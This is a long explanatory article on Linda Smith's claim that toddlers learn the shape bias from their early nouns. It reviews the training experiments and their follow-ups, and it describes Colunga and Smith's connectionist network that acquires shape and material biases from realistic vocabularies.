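# Linda B. Smith on learning to learn words: how toddlers and neural networks acquire a shape bias

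## The shape bias and Smith's claim that it is learned

The shape bias is young children's tendency to extend a new object name to things of the same shape, whatever their colour, size or material. A two-year-old who hears an adult call an unfamiliar wooden object a "dax" will usually accept a cloth-covered or much larger copy as another dax and reject a differently shaped object made of the same wood. Few psychologists doubt that children do this, but the eye-tracking study *How children generalize novel nouns* points out that psychologists disagree about why.

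Linda B. Smith, a psychologist at Indiana University, argues that children acquire the shape bias from the first object names they learn, and that it then makes later names easier to learn. "Children learn how to learn language," Hockema and Smith wrote in *Learning your language, outside-in and inside-out* (2009), "and they get better as they go along."

### One word, many possible meanings

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the classic statement of the problem in *Word and Object* (1960), and Smith, Jones and colleagues retell it in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002). A traveller who doesn't know the local language sees a native speaker point into the distance and say "Gavagai!" The traveller can't tell from the pointing whether the word refers to a whole object, a part such as a tail, a property such as green or soft, or some combination, like a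 tail on green grass.

Soja noted in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings* (1987) that when a mother points at a cup and says "cup" to her toddler, the gesture leaves open meanings like "a kitchen object" or "an object with a flat bottom surface". Pointing at more cups may not rule these out, because most cups fit them too.

Colunga and Smith (2003), in *The emergence of abstract ideas*, describe two phases of word learning. Early on, a child needs to hear a label many times, in many contexts and for a variety of instances, before she knows what it covers. Later she may acquire four or five words a day, and she seems to learn the whole range of things that share a name from hearing it used once. Any theory of word learning has to explain both the slow start and the later speed.

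Part of the explanation must be an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. Without one, a learner could never generalize from a single cup to cups in general. The term applies whatever the source of the preference, and Smith and her opponents disagree about that source.

### The dax experiment

Barbara Landau, Smith and Susan Jones introduced the standard way of measuring the bias in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* in 1988. An experimenter put a U-shaped object on the table and told the child, "This is a dax." The object was wooden, blue and about two inches across, according to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*. The child then saw test objects that differed from the original in size, material or shape, and had to say which of them was also a dax.

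Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, who adapted the procedure for a border collie, describe a version in which two- and three-year-olds and adults chose between pairs of objects with the original dax still in view. They list cloth-covered wood and sponge among the materials, and a largest copy four times the size of the original. Yoshida and Smith (2003), in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions*, mention metal mesh and a hundredfold increase in size. The retellings differ on such details and agree on the result: children extended the name to objects of the same shape despite large changes in size and material. (The collie went by size after a short acquaintance with the word and leaned towards texture after a long one.)

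The experiment also had a control in which some participants saw the same objects but were asked which were alike, with no mention of a "dax". Children's choices were then less systematic, according to *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review of thirty years of shape-bias research by Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues. If toddlers simply found shape more interesting than colour or material, they should have sorted by shape with or without a name.

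Researchers now call this procedure the novel noun generalization task. Because the name and the objects are all new to the child, she can't rely on knowledge of a particular category, and her choice reflects what she expects of names in general. The shapes are simple and the match in shape is exact, so she needs little ability to analyse complicated forms. According to *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, the child has to know that shape is the property most likely to matter and be able to attend to it selectively.

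Kucker and colleagues concede that by current standards the first study had too few participants and weak statistical tests. They base their case for the bias on the three decades of experiments that followed.

Those experiments also showed that children prefer to match by shape only for some kinds of things. Colunga and Smith describe a 1991 study by Nancy Soja and colleagues with children of 24 and 30 months. The children chose the shape match when the new name was for a solid object, and the material match when it was for a nonsolid substance such as face cream or sand. The preference for material is known as the material bias. When the named object has eyes, children tend to look for a match in other properties, such as texture, as well as shape. A child of two and a half therefore seems to have acquired a set of expectations about which properties matter for which kinds of things.

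### Two levels of generalization

Smith's explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of generalization a child can make from the same few words. A child who has seen several balls and several cups can learn that balls are round and that cups are cup-shaped. These are first-order generalizations, each about what unites one named category, and they let her recognize a ball she has never seen before. She can also notice that balls resemble one another in shape, as do cups, and that object names in general may therefore go by shape. This is a second-order generalization, about what kind of property unites named categories. It can help her with a word she has never heard, which first-order generalizations can't do.

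If the two kinds of knowledge are distinct, a familiar name and an invented one should draw a child's attention to different properties of the same object. Yoshida and Smith tested this with three-year-olds in Indiana and in Niigata, Japan. They built objects that belonged to no familiar category and gave them familiar names. For example, a piece of green clay of ambiguous shape could be called an "egg" (a category adults judge to be based on shape) or a "pickle" (where colour matters more). The child then picked which of three other objects had the same name. One matched the clay in shape, one in colour and one in material. Children attended to shape when the name was invented or was one like "egg", but not when it was one like "pickle". So a child can have specific knowledge about pickles alongside a general expectation about names, and use the general expectation when she knows nothing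 more specific.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman named this sort of expectation in 1955, well before psychologists took it up. He imagined someone emptying several bags of marbles from a stack and finding that some hold only black marbles and others only white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag in the stack. One marble would normally reveal little about the rest of a bag, but she can reasonably conclude that the whole bag is black because she has learned that each bag is uniform in colour. Goodman called this background belief an overhypothesis. It determines how much she can conclude from one marble, without specifying the new bag's colour.

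Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the example into a statistical model and applied the same idea to the shape bias. Each bag *i* has its own mix of colours, θᵢ. The mixes come from a common Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are β, the average mix across the stack, and α, which controls how closely individual bags match that average. When α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour, and when α is large, every bag looks like the stack as a whole. Acquiring the overhypothesis means inferring from the bags already opened that α is small.

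After ten all-white and ten all-black bags, the model inferred from a single black marble that a new bag was probably almost entirely black. A version with α and β fixed in advance learned nothing about the new bag from the other twenty. The same reasoning applies to object names, with categories in place of bags. Because α is small for shape and larger for colour and material, one dax is enough to predict the shape of the others.

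The model also raises an awkward question: if learning needs constraints, what constrains the learning of constraints? Kemp and colleagues answer that something at the top level has to be given in advance, but that it can be much weaker and more general than the belief the learner ends up with. Their model starts with only a mild expectation that bags will be uniform.

### Built-in constraints, or trained attention

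Before 2002, most developmental psychologists had a different explanation for how children escape Quine's problem, and Ellen Markman of Stanford University was its leading proponent. Markman argued in *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints* (1991) that no adult, let alone a two-year-old, could settle on a word's meaning by considering every hypothesis with an open mind, so children must come to the task with biases that rule out most hypotheses.

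*Constraints on Word Meaning in Early Language-Acquisition* (1994) describes three constraints. Under the whole-object assumption, a child takes a new word to refer to a whole object rather than to its parts, substance or colour. Under the taxonomic assumption, she extends the word to things of the same kind. Under the mutual exclusivity assumption, she avoids giving one object two labels, so if she hears an unfamiliar word in the presence of a cup and a strange gadget, she infers that it probably refers to the gadget.

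This answers Quine directly, and it explains why children learning different languages should arrive at similar categories. It has more trouble explaining why children learn their first words so slowly if the constraints are there from the beginning. Markman saw the difficulty, and in the 1991 chapter she tries to reconcile the view with conflicting evidence on whether children just starting to acquire language have the constraints at all.

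From 1995 on, Smith proposed that learning names trains children's attention. She began with a chapter titled *Self-Organizing Processes in Learning to Learn Words*, and her view later became known as the attentional learning account. It relies on an ordinary mechanism seen in laboratory studies of learning, in which a cue that regularly accompanies a property that matters comes to draw attention to that property by itself. A child repeatedly hears "This is a ___" while looking at things whose shape determines the name. Eventually the phrase itself draws her attention to shape, even if she holds no beliefs about words.

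One prediction is that a child's attention during naming should be automatic and hard to influence by giving her reasons. Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, tested this with three-year-olds and college students, using made-up gadgets that each had a large base with smaller parts attached. In some experiments they demonstrated the gadget's function, which depended on either the base or the parts. Adults took the function into account when judging which gadgets were alike and which shared a name. The children took it into account only when judging likeness. Making the bases larger, and so more eye-catching, did shift the children's naming.

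That is good evidence that three-year-olds don't use reasoning to work out which things a new name applies to, at least not reasoning about what the things are for. It is weaker evidence that they learned to behave this way, because a built-in reflex would be just as unaffected by reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how far the two camps contradict each other. In 2002 Smith and her co-authors wrote that built-in constraints may not be needed. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2010) took a softer position in *Knowledge as Process*. They argued that saying a child assumes one label per object describes her behavior, while saying that cues compete for her attention proposes a mechanism behind it. Both can be true, just as someone may eat a cookie because of hunger and also because of a change in hormone levels. This seems right about mechanism, but the two camps still disagree about whether a child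 prefers shape before she has learned many names or acquires the preference by learning them.

Differences among children support the claim that the shape bias is learned, but don't prove it. When Smith, Colunga and Yoshida pooled results from several of their experiments, children who could say more names for artifacts also extended new names by shape more consistently, with a correlation of .60. Kucker and colleagues add that vocabulary size predicts the bias better than age does. But this kind of correlation could arise because learning words produces the bias, because the bias helps children learn words, or because something else speeds up both. Smith thinks the first two are both true, but a correlation can't establish that.

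### The four steps

The 2002 paper breaks the proposal into four steps, each of which can fail separately.

Step 1 is slow. The child attaches the name "ball" to a particular ball and "cup" to a particular cup, and does so again with each new instance she meets. Nobody disputes that toddlers can do this, but if early nouns mostly named things alike in colour, the same process would produce a colour bias. The account therefore depends on what children's first nouns refer to. Smith and Larissa Samuelson had reported in 1999 that most of them name things of similar shape, with exceptions such as "cheese".

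In step 2, the child makes first-order generalizations, such as that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. An experimenter can test for this by teaching the child a name for a couple of objects and seeing whether the child extends it to a new object of the same shape.

Most of the argument depends on step 3, the second-order generalization. A test of this step has to use a name and objects that the child has never met, because otherwise the child could succeed through step 2 alone. It also needs comparison groups. Children who handle the same objects without hearing names would show whether names matter, and children who learn names for categories with no common organizing property would show whether the regularity matters. In the 2002 experiments, only toddlers who had both the names and the regularity passed. If the mechanism is as general as Smith says, training should also be able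 to instil a different bias, as Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues did with objects' functions in *Beyond the Shape of Things* (2021).

Smith and colleagues raise a possible objection to their own account in a footnote. A child can hardly generalize over shape unless she already perceives it as a separate property, which would mean that something was built in after all. They reply that in computer simulations, learning categories can itself teach a learner to distinguish dimensions that it did not distinguish at first. They leave open which of these happens in children. Even if the ability to perceive shape separately is innate, that is much less to build in than the knowledge that objects are named by shape.

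Step 4 concerns word learning outside the laboratory. A child who attends to shape whenever she hears a new object name should need fewer examples per word, so her vocabulary should grow faster. The evidence has to come from words she was not taught in the experiment, and the gain should appear in object names but not in other words. It must also rule out the possibility that parents in a word-learning study start naming more things at home. The 2002 study addressed these points but did not measure attention directly. Smith and her colleagues inferred its role because training on shape preceded faster learning, and they said that measuring it directly was a task for future work.

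Step 4 also leads back to step 1. Each name the child now learns more quickly adds another named category, usually one organized by shape, which strengthens the generalization that helped her learn it. This gradual process could produce the change from slow to fast word learning without a new ability appearing. It also implies that a small early boost could have large effects, and that a child who starts slowly could fall further behind. Kucker and colleagues report that late talkers do not show the same shape bias as children whose vocabularies grow at the usual rate. That fits the loop, although some other cause might be delaying both their vocabulary and their shape bias.

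## Training toddlers on object names: the experiments and their follow-ups

To go beyond correlational evidence, Smith and four colleagues tried to produce the shape bias through training. They taught children too young to have the bias a few names for objects grouped by shape. Then they tested whether the children applied unfamiliar names by shape and whether they learned ordinary nouns faster at home. They reported two such experiments in the 2002 paper. The effects were large, but each group had only eight children.

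### Four invented names in seven weeks

Sixteen children, each about 17 months old, took part in the first experiment. A randomly chosen half came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks to play with specially made toys. The toys came in four kinds, "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug", with two objects of each kind. The two zups had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture.

The experimenter, a parent and the child played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out a third object, said that it was not a zup, and put it away. This object matched one zup in colour and the other in texture but had a different shape. The contrast was meant to make the shape the pair shared stand out. Each child had 20 minutes of training a week, or a little over two hours by the end.

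In week 8 the children took a test of first-order generalization. The experimenter held up one of the training toys, named it, and asked for another from a set of three unfamiliar objects. One matched the toy only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture, so a child choosing at random would pick the shape match a third of the time. The trained children picked it 88% of the time and the untrained children 36%. A week later the experimenters tested second-order generalization by repeating the procedure with all new names and objects. The trained children chose by shape 70% of the time and the untrained children 34%.

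The second result is more surprising because these children knew so few words. Samuelson (2000), in *Attentional Biases in Artificial Noun Learning Tasks*, describes an earlier test of 58 untrained children, in which the shape bias was not reliable until a child could say about 150 nouns. Smith's team had parents fill in a vocabulary checklist in weeks 1 and 8, and the reported gains imply that both groups began with 16 to 18 object names. The trained children then added an average of 41.4 object names, and the untrained children added 13.8. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

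The trained children showed the shape bias when they could say fewer than 60 object names, though it normally appears at about 150 nouns. They had also learned about 28 more real object names than the untrained children, none of which the experimenters had taught them.

But the trained children's parents had also spent seven sessions watching an adult name things, and they may have done the same at home. Smith and colleagues designed the second experiment to deal with this possibility.

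### Removing the names or the regularity

The second experiment had 24 new children of the same age, in three groups of eight, and six training sessions instead of seven. One group received the original training. A second group had the same eight toys, re-sorted so that two of the named pairs matched in colour and two in texture. The third group played with the original same-shaped pairs, but instead of naming them the experimenter said things like "here is one, here is another".

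| Training | Choices by the trained property, familiar toys | Choices by shape, new names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Names, pairs alike in shape | 66% | 65% |
| Names, pairs alike in colour or texture | 67% | 34% |
| No names, pairs alike in shape | 62% | 32% |

The colour-and-texture group controlled for the possibility that parents were copying the laboratory's naming at home. These children heard as many names as the first group, and their parents watched as much naming. Two scorers who did not know the hypotheses counted how often the experimenter named the toys and how often the children looked at them, and found no reliable differences between the groups. If parents' copying explained the first group's vocabulary growth, this group's vocabulary should have grown as fast, but by the fifth weekly checklist the first group was reliably ahead in object names.

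These children also learned the names they were taught, extending each one by the right property, colour for some names and texture for others, about as consistently as the first group used shape. But they had no single property that they could carry over to a new name.

The results from the children who heard no names show that handling toys in same-shaped pairs is not enough. These children had certainly noticed the shapes, because when the experimenter first named one of their familiar toys and asked for another, they chose the shape match 62% of the time. With unfamiliar objects they chose at chance, so learning that particular toys go together by shape had not given them any expectation about names in general. By the seventh checklist, they too had fallen behind the first group in object names, while vocabulary for other words grew at similar rates in all three groups.

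### Did the training speed up word learning?

Eight children is very few for a claim about vocabulary, because toddlers differ so much. In Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues' later study, one 17-month-old could say 3 words and another 206. With groups this small, random assignment can easily put an extra fast learner or two in one group. Getting the effect in both experiments makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The paper also reports the same value, t(7) = 5.44, for the trained children's second-order result in both experiments, although the percentages differ. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.

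Parents also supplied all the vocabulary figures, and watching the naming lessons might have made them notice more new nouns. The colour-and-texture group partly controls for this, since those parents watched naming lessons too.

In Smith's account, the shape bias develops before word learning speeds up. The experiments can't confirm this order, because the team tested for second-order generalization only at the end, several weeks after the children's vocabularies had begun to diverge.

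The second experiment's main weakness is that it had no untrained group. The children taught shape-based names learned object names faster than the other two groups, but that would also happen if the other two kinds of training had slowed children down. This is quite plausible for the colour-and-texture group, who had learned something misleading about how nouns work, but less plausible for the children who heard no names. The first experiment had an untrained group, but the parents' experience also differed between its groups. The case for a speed-up therefore depends on combining the two experiments, since each controls for something the other doesn't.

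Samuelson's own training study supplies the missing comparison, using real nouns that children don't usually learn until after 26 months. Twenty children aged 15 to 21 months visited for nine weeks. Half learned twelve names for solid things grouped by shape, such as "bucket", "pear" and "ladder", and half learned twelve names for nonsolid things grouped by material, such as "glitter", "lotion" and "Jell-O". By week 9 the first group had a shape bias, but they overgeneralized it to nonsolids such as hair gel and face cream. The second group had not acquired a material bias.

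The vocabularies of the two groups grew at the same rate during the nine weeks. A month later, the children who had learned shape-based nouns could say significantly more words than those who had learned names for substances. Because the substance training might have held the second group back, Samuelson brought in ten more children, matched for age and vocabulary, who made the same nine visits without any noun training. Their vocabularies did not differ from those of the substance group. *Statistical regularities in vocabulary guide language acquisition in connectionist models and 15-20-month-olds* (2002), Samuelson's journal article on this work, also concludes that only children who learned typical shape-based nouns developed the bias and began learning words faster.

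This is the best evidence that the training speeds children up rather than that the comparison conditions slow them down. But finding no difference between two groups of ten is weak evidence that there is none, and the untrained children came from a separate experiment rather than from the same random draw. Smith's trained children also pulled ahead during the training, while Samuelson's did so only after it had ended, and neither study explains this difference.

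These experiments did not measure attention directly. In a later study, *Vocabulary and automatic attention*, Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues did so by filming the faces of children aged 17 to 31 months during the novel noun generalization task. Before hearing the name, the children looked equally at the shape match and the material match. After hearing it, those who could say more nouns looked sooner at the object they went on to choose, while those with fewer nouns glanced back and forth more. This is consistent with the idea that naming comes to direct attention automatically as vocabulary grows. But the researchers did not train the children, so the study can't establish whether learning nouns caused the difference.

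### Varied examples and a bias for function

If the bias comes from the examples a child sees, changing the examples should change the bias. Perry, Samuelson and colleagues tested this in *Learn locally, think globally* (2010) with sixteen 18-month-olds, who learned twelve categories. Half saw very similar examples of each category, and half saw varied ones. Healio (2010) reported that the children who had seen varied examples then extended new names for solids by shape and for nonsolids by material, a distinction that children don't usually make until about three.

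This bias is more useful than the one Samuelson's children learned, because they overgeneralized shape to nonsolids. It also fits Smith's account, since it is easier to find out what matters about buckets when they differ in everything except shape. But Perry and colleagues could not say exactly why variety helped, and they again had only eight children in each group.

Teaching a bias for function is a harder test of Smith's mechanism, because a child can see an object's shape at once but has to watch someone use it to learn what it does. In Birmingham, Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues gave twelve 17-month-olds seven weekly sessions modelled on Smith's. Both objects called a "kiv" cut Play-Doh and both called a "dax" picked up flowers with a magnet, but the two objects in each pair differed in shape and colour. Twelve other infants played with the same objects but heard no names and saw no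 demonstrations.

The trained infants extended familiar names by function 57% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. For new names, the figures were 58% and 40%. Infants can therefore learn a general expectation about names years before they would normally have it, which supports Smith's view of the mechanism. But Samuelson's failure to teach a material bias suggests a limit, and Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude that infants learn only biases that their experience outside the laboratory strongly supports.

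The function training did not reliably speed up vocabulary growth. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues point to the control group, which, unlike Smith's untrained children, already favoured shape by the end of the study. If function and shape biases are about equally good guides to everyday nouns, neither group would have had an advantage in learning them. Smith and colleagues said in 2002 that a trained bias would help at home only if it matched the categories children meet there. Function does match many of those categories, so it is hard to tell whether the result counts for or against their account.

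The null result is also less definite than it sounds. The trained infants' average vocabulary grew from 56 to 136 words and the others' from 45 to 104, so the trained group gained about 21 more words. The confidence interval for the difference in final vocabulary ran from 43 words fewer to 108 words more for the trained group. A study this imprecise could easily miss an effect as big as the one Smith reported.

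### Late talkers

If some children are slow to learn words because they lack the shape bias, teaching it to them might help. *Late Talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities* (Zuniga-Montanez and Krott, 2024) tested this with fourteen children aged two and three whose vocabularies were below the 25th percentile for their age. Seven received Smith's shape training. The other seven learned 28 real words, such as "giraffe" and "blanket", because Britain's National Health Service, which helped recruit the children, required the control group to receive something useful too.

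After the shape training, children used shape to extend the trained names 56.6% of the time, compared with 37.5% in the control group. With new names and objects, they did so 39.3% of the time, which was close to chance, compared with 34.7% in the control group. They had learned the shapes of the objects they were taught to name, but not that object names generally go by shape.

Zuniga-Montanez and Krott argue that the sample was large enough to detect second-order generalization, because it detected first-order generalization and because Smith had used groups of eight. This isn't convincing, because applying a lesson to new names is harder than applying it to familiar ones, so the effect may well be smaller and need more children to detect. The children's starting vocabularies also varied widely, from 1 to 186 words. Zuniga-Montanez and Krott do acknowledge that seven weeks may have been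 too short.

Vocabulary grew at about the same rate in both groups, by 7.7 words a week after shape training and 8.4 after training on real words. Late talkers without any intervention usually gain three to five words a week. Perhaps both kinds of training helped, or perhaps the children who started with larger vocabularies raised both averages. The study provides little evidence on whether a shape bias speeds up word learning, because the children never acquired one that extended to new names.

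Late talkers may not generally lack the shape bias. Kucker and colleagues cite studies in which late talkers had little or no shape bias and some preferred texture, but they also cite a 2017 study by Eliana Colunga and Clare Sims in which both late and early talkers had a robust shape bias for solid objects. Only the early talkers in that study also had a material bias for nonsolids, so the late talkers lacked the knowledge of when shape is the wrong property to use.

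### Can children learn words without the bias?

Autistic children provide a different kind of evidence, because many of them build large vocabularies. Potrzeba, Fein and Naigles (2015), in *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism*, followed 32 autistic and 35 typically developing children. The two groups had similar language scores at the start. Every four months the researchers visited the children at home and showed them a video of an unfamiliar object, followed by a shape match and a colour match side by side. A child counted as having the shape bias if she looked longer at the shape match when the voice on the video had named the object than when it hadn't.

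The typically developing children had the shape bias as a group from 20 months. At that age they spent 55% of their looking time on the shape match after hearing a name and 49% without one. The autistic group did not have the bias at any of six visits, the last at an average age of 54 months, even though they could say more than 100 nouns on average by the second visit.

Individual children varied a lot. Thirteen of the 32 autistic children showed the bias at more than half of their visits, including two who did not speak at all. Five whom the researchers had classed as highly verbal showed it at fewer than half. Even so, children with larger vocabularies tended to have a stronger bias. A stronger bias at the fourth visit also predicted a larger vocabulary eight months later, but it explained only about 5% of the variation, compared with 70% for the vocabulary the child already had.

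Looking time is a noisy measure, and the original object had left the screen by the time the child had to compare the other two. But these children did well on other tests in the same format, and an earlier, smaller study by the same group found no bias when autistic children pointed at real objects. So it seems children can learn many nouns without a consistent shape bias. Smith's account allows for this, since it holds that the bias helps children learn nouns but isn't required. An observational study also can't show how quickly these children would have learned with the bias.

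Potrzeba and colleagues also raise a possibility that fits Smith's account less well. Some psychologists think children extend names by shape because shape indicates what an object's maker intended it to be. Many autistic children have difficulty understanding other people's intentions, which would explain a missing shape bias without appeal to trained attention.

### The question of replication

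In 2019, after many well-known findings in psychology had failed to replicate, Kucker and colleagues argued that repeating experiments exactly is only part of the answer. Small changes in method change what children do, and the researchers think these differences are informative. For example, children extend names for deformable things by shape when they must choose between two objects, but also accept material matches when the experimenter asks about each object separately. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually encounter foods like applesauce, pay more attention to material than those at an ordinary table. Explaining why results vary in these ways is a harder test of a theory than predicting the same result twice.

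This is a good defence of the shape bias itself, which many laboratories have found with many methods, but a weaker defence of the claim that teaching the bias speeds up vocabulary growth. The only evidence Kucker and colleagues cite for that claim is the experiments by Smith, Samuelson and Perry, who all co-wrote the review. These studies are small, Samuelson worked on all of them, and varying the method doesn't make up for testing so few children.

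Neither the 2019 review nor the two Birmingham papers mention a large direct replication of the 2002 experiments. The Birmingham researchers stayed close to Smith's procedure, but they taught function in one study and worked with late talkers in the other. Their results therefore do little to strengthen or weaken the original finding about shape in typically developing toddlers, which is based on a few dozen children.

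## How Colunga and Smith's network acquires the bias from a vocabulary

Children in a training study have already had more than a year of other experience, so it's hard to say how much of what they do comes from the names they have learned. A computer model starts with only what its designers give it. In *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds* (2005), Colunga and Smith used a connectionist network, a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with experience. They taught it a small vocabulary with the same regularities as toddlers' nouns, then tested it on things it had never encountered.

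### The regularities in early nouns

The regularities came from *Early noun vocabularies* (Samuelson and Smith, 1999), which analysed 312 nouns from the MacArthur inventory, the standard American vocabulary checklist. Thirteen students judged whether the things each noun names are solid, and whether they are alike in shape, colour or material. A noun counted as shape-based, for example, only if at least 11 students agreed that the things it names are alike in shape.

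By this rule, 197 of the nouns named solid things and 14 named nonsolid ones. The students could not agree on most of the rest, such as "pillow" and "egg". Overall, 150 nouns were shape-based and 51 were material-based. Of the nouns for solid things, 61% were shape-based. A child who extended every name for a solid thing by shape would usually be right, but there would be many exceptions.

The 2005 paper gives a much higher figure, 88%, because Colunga and Smith used a narrower list of 149 names for objects and substances and required only 70% agreement. They had Japanese speakers judge 167 nouns from the Japanese checklist in the same way, and 96% of the nouns for solid things were shape-based. Most names for nonsolids were material-based, 84% in English and 90% in Japanese. But only about half of the material-based nouns named nonsolids, so the link between nonsolids and material is weaker,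 and it also rests on fewer words.

Samuelson and Smith found no sign that a shape bias produces these vocabularies by leading children to learn shape-based nouns first and ignore the others. Names for solid things in shape-based categories made up about 40% of children's nouns at every vocabulary size, from under 50 nouns to over 250. Shape-based nouns made up 58% of those parents used most often when playing with their children, so children may simply be learning what they hear. Colunga and Smith cite an older finding that vocabularies of fewer than 25 nouns hardly show the pattern. That is hard to reconcile with the 1999 data, in which the children with the smallest vocabularies knew 18 nouns on average, 11 of them shape-based.

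### How the network learns

The network has three layers. The word layer has one unit for each word. The perceptual layer has twelve units for a thing's shape, twelve for its material, and two for its solidity, one for solid and one for nonsolid. A hidden layer of thirty units connects these two layers. Since they have no direct connection, the network can learn how words and properties go together only through the hidden layer.

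To present a ball, the program switches on the unit for "ball", the unit for solid, and a pattern of twelve ones and zeros that stands for the shape of all balls. It fills in the material at random, so the next ball has the same shape pattern but a different material. For a substance like sand, the material pattern stays the same and the shape varies.

The network learns by a method called contrastive Hebbian learning. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time. The contrastive version does this in a clamped phase, in which the program holds the word and perceptual units at the correct pattern. In a free phase the program lets the network settle by itself, and then weakens the connections between units that are active together. The change in the connection between units *i* and *j* in each phase is

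Δwᵢⱼ = phase × η × aᵢ × aⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the two units, which range from 0 to 1. The learning rate η is .001, and the phase is +1 when clamped and −1 when free. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of .9 in both phases, while the "ball" unit has an activation of 1 when clamped but only .4 when free. The connection between them gains .0009 and loses .00036, for a net gain of .00054. Once the network produces the correct pattern by itself, the gains and losses cancel out and the connections stop changing.

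The same shape units are active whenever the word "ball" is active, so the changes to their connections add up over many balls. The material units vary at random from one ball to the next, so the changes to their connections mostly don't add up. As a result, the network learns the first-order generalization that balls are round.

The second-order generalization depends on different words sharing the hidden layer. "Ball", "cup" and "spoon" have different shape patterns, but all three use the same twelve shape units and turn on the solid unit. Learning them together makes the hidden layer respond more to shape than to material whenever the solid unit is on. A new shape is another combination of the same twelve units, so the hidden layer emphasizes it too, even though nobody programmed a rule about shape.

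The test shapes were also new only in a limited sense, because Colunga and Smith drew the training and test patterns at random from the same range of possibilities. They acknowledge the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's point that a network may need training examples from across that range to generalize so broadly.

### How the network "chooses"

The network can't point at an object, so Colunga and Smith calculate its choice from its hidden layer. They present an unfamiliar exemplar, then an object that matches it only in shape, then one that matches it only in material. They record the hidden-layer pattern for each and measure how much each match's pattern differs from the exemplar's. They then subtract each difference from the largest difference in the simulations to get a similarity. The probability of a shape choice is the shape match's similarity divided by the sum of the two similarities.

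As an invented example, suppose the largest difference is 10, the shape match differs from the exemplar by 2, and the material match differs from it by 6. Subtracting each difference from 10 gives similarities of 8 and 4, so the probability of a shape choice is 8/12, or about 67%. For an untrained network with no bias, it would be near 50%.

### From a perfect vocabulary to a realistic one

Colunga and Smith began with an artificially perfect vocabulary. Half of its words named solid things alike in shape, and half named nonsolid things alike in material. They trained ten networks on it that differed only in their random starting connections. None had a bias before training. Afterwards, eight had both a shape bias for solids and a material bias for nonsolids, and the other two had one of the biases. The results were nearly identical when Colunga and Smith added irrelevant information about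 size and location, so that the relevant property made up only a quarter of the description.

It wasn't obvious that this would work, because a similar network of Samuelson's had learned only one bias at a time. In *Statistical regularities in vocabulary guide language acquisition in connectionist models and 15-20-month-olds*, that network acquired a shape bias from a realistic early vocabulary but applied it to nonsolids too, as the toddlers in Samuelson's training study did. A second simulation suggested that this happened because shape-based names dominated the vocabulary. The 2005 result shows that this kind of network can learn when each property matters, given clear enough evidence.

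The next vocabulary had 24 categories, most of them solid, and included exceptions in roughly the proportions found in early English nouns. Colunga and Smith also gave nonsolids a narrower range of shapes, since a puddle or a heap of sand can't be shaped like a chair. All ten networks acquired both biases.

Only the shape bias for solids clearly came from the vocabulary. The networks already favoured material for nonsolids before any training, because nonsolid shapes were so alike that any two nonsolids differed mostly in material. The ten-out-of-ten result for nonsolids is therefore weaker evidence of learning than the eight-out-of-ten result for solids.

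Colunga and Smith predicted from this accident that young toddlers would match nonsolids by material if the substances were in natural shapes, but not if someone had sculpted them into more distinctive ones. They tested twelve children aged 18 to 28 months with materials such as shaving cream and toothpaste mixed with glitter. The children chose the material match more often than chance when the substance was in a mound or a smear, but only at chance when it was in a squared-off U or a circle with a slice missing.

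This is a good use of a model because earlier experiments had mostly used sculpted nonsolids and found that the material bias develops late. But it supports the assumption about shapes more than the account of learning, because the network made the prediction before it had learned any words.

### Keeping solids and nonsolids apart

The early nouns have another regularity, which Colunga and Smith noticed while preparing the training set. Things with the same name are nearly always all solid or all nonsolid. In the English list, "egg" was the only exception. A learner who learns this should hesitate to give a wooden U and a U made of shaving cream the same name, even though they have the same shape.

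When Colunga and Smith changed the shape match for a solid exemplar from solid to nonsolid, the trained networks lost their preference for shape and performed at chance. Given a solid exemplar, twelve children aged 30 to 36 months chose the solid material match over a same-shaped thing made of shaving cream or hair gel more often than chance. The comparison condition, in which everything was solid, was less convincing because the children's preference for shape was not statistically significant.

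The reverse test, with nonsolid exemplars and eighteen children, is harder to interpret. The children did not extend the name to a hardened version of the same material, but they were also at chance when the material match was nonsolid. They therefore showed no material bias in this test, and a mismatch in solidity had little to disrupt. In their 2003 paper, however, Colunga and Smith described a test of the same design in which children did choose the nonsolid material match. The clearest result was that children chose the nonsolid shape match more often than chance, as the networks did, when the hardened match also had sharp edges and corners.

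### Japanese, English and count nouns

If the biases come from vocabulary, children learning different languages should differ where their vocabularies do. In 1997, Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner had found such a difference between two-year-olds learning English and those learning Japanese. Both groups extended names for complex solid objects by shape. For solids in simple shapes, the English learners still went by shape, while the Japanese learners had no clear preference.

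Colunga and Smith trained one set of networks on a vocabulary modelled on early Japanese nouns and another on the English one. The Japanese networks behaved like Japanese children, but the English networks treated simple solids like nonsolids and favoured material, which English-speaking children don't do. The two vocabularies were too similar to explain the difference between the two groups of children.

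Grammar seemed to be the missing factor. English distinguishes count nouns, as in "a cup" and "two cups", from mass nouns, as in "some water", but Japanese does not. Of the English categories that were both solid and shape-based, 95% had count nouns as names. Colunga and Smith added two units to mark whether a noun was count or mass and retrained the English networks.

| Training vocabulary | Complex solids | Simple solids | Nonsolids |
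|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Shape | No preference | Material |
| English | Shape | Material | Material |
| English with count and mass nouns | Shape | Shape | Material |

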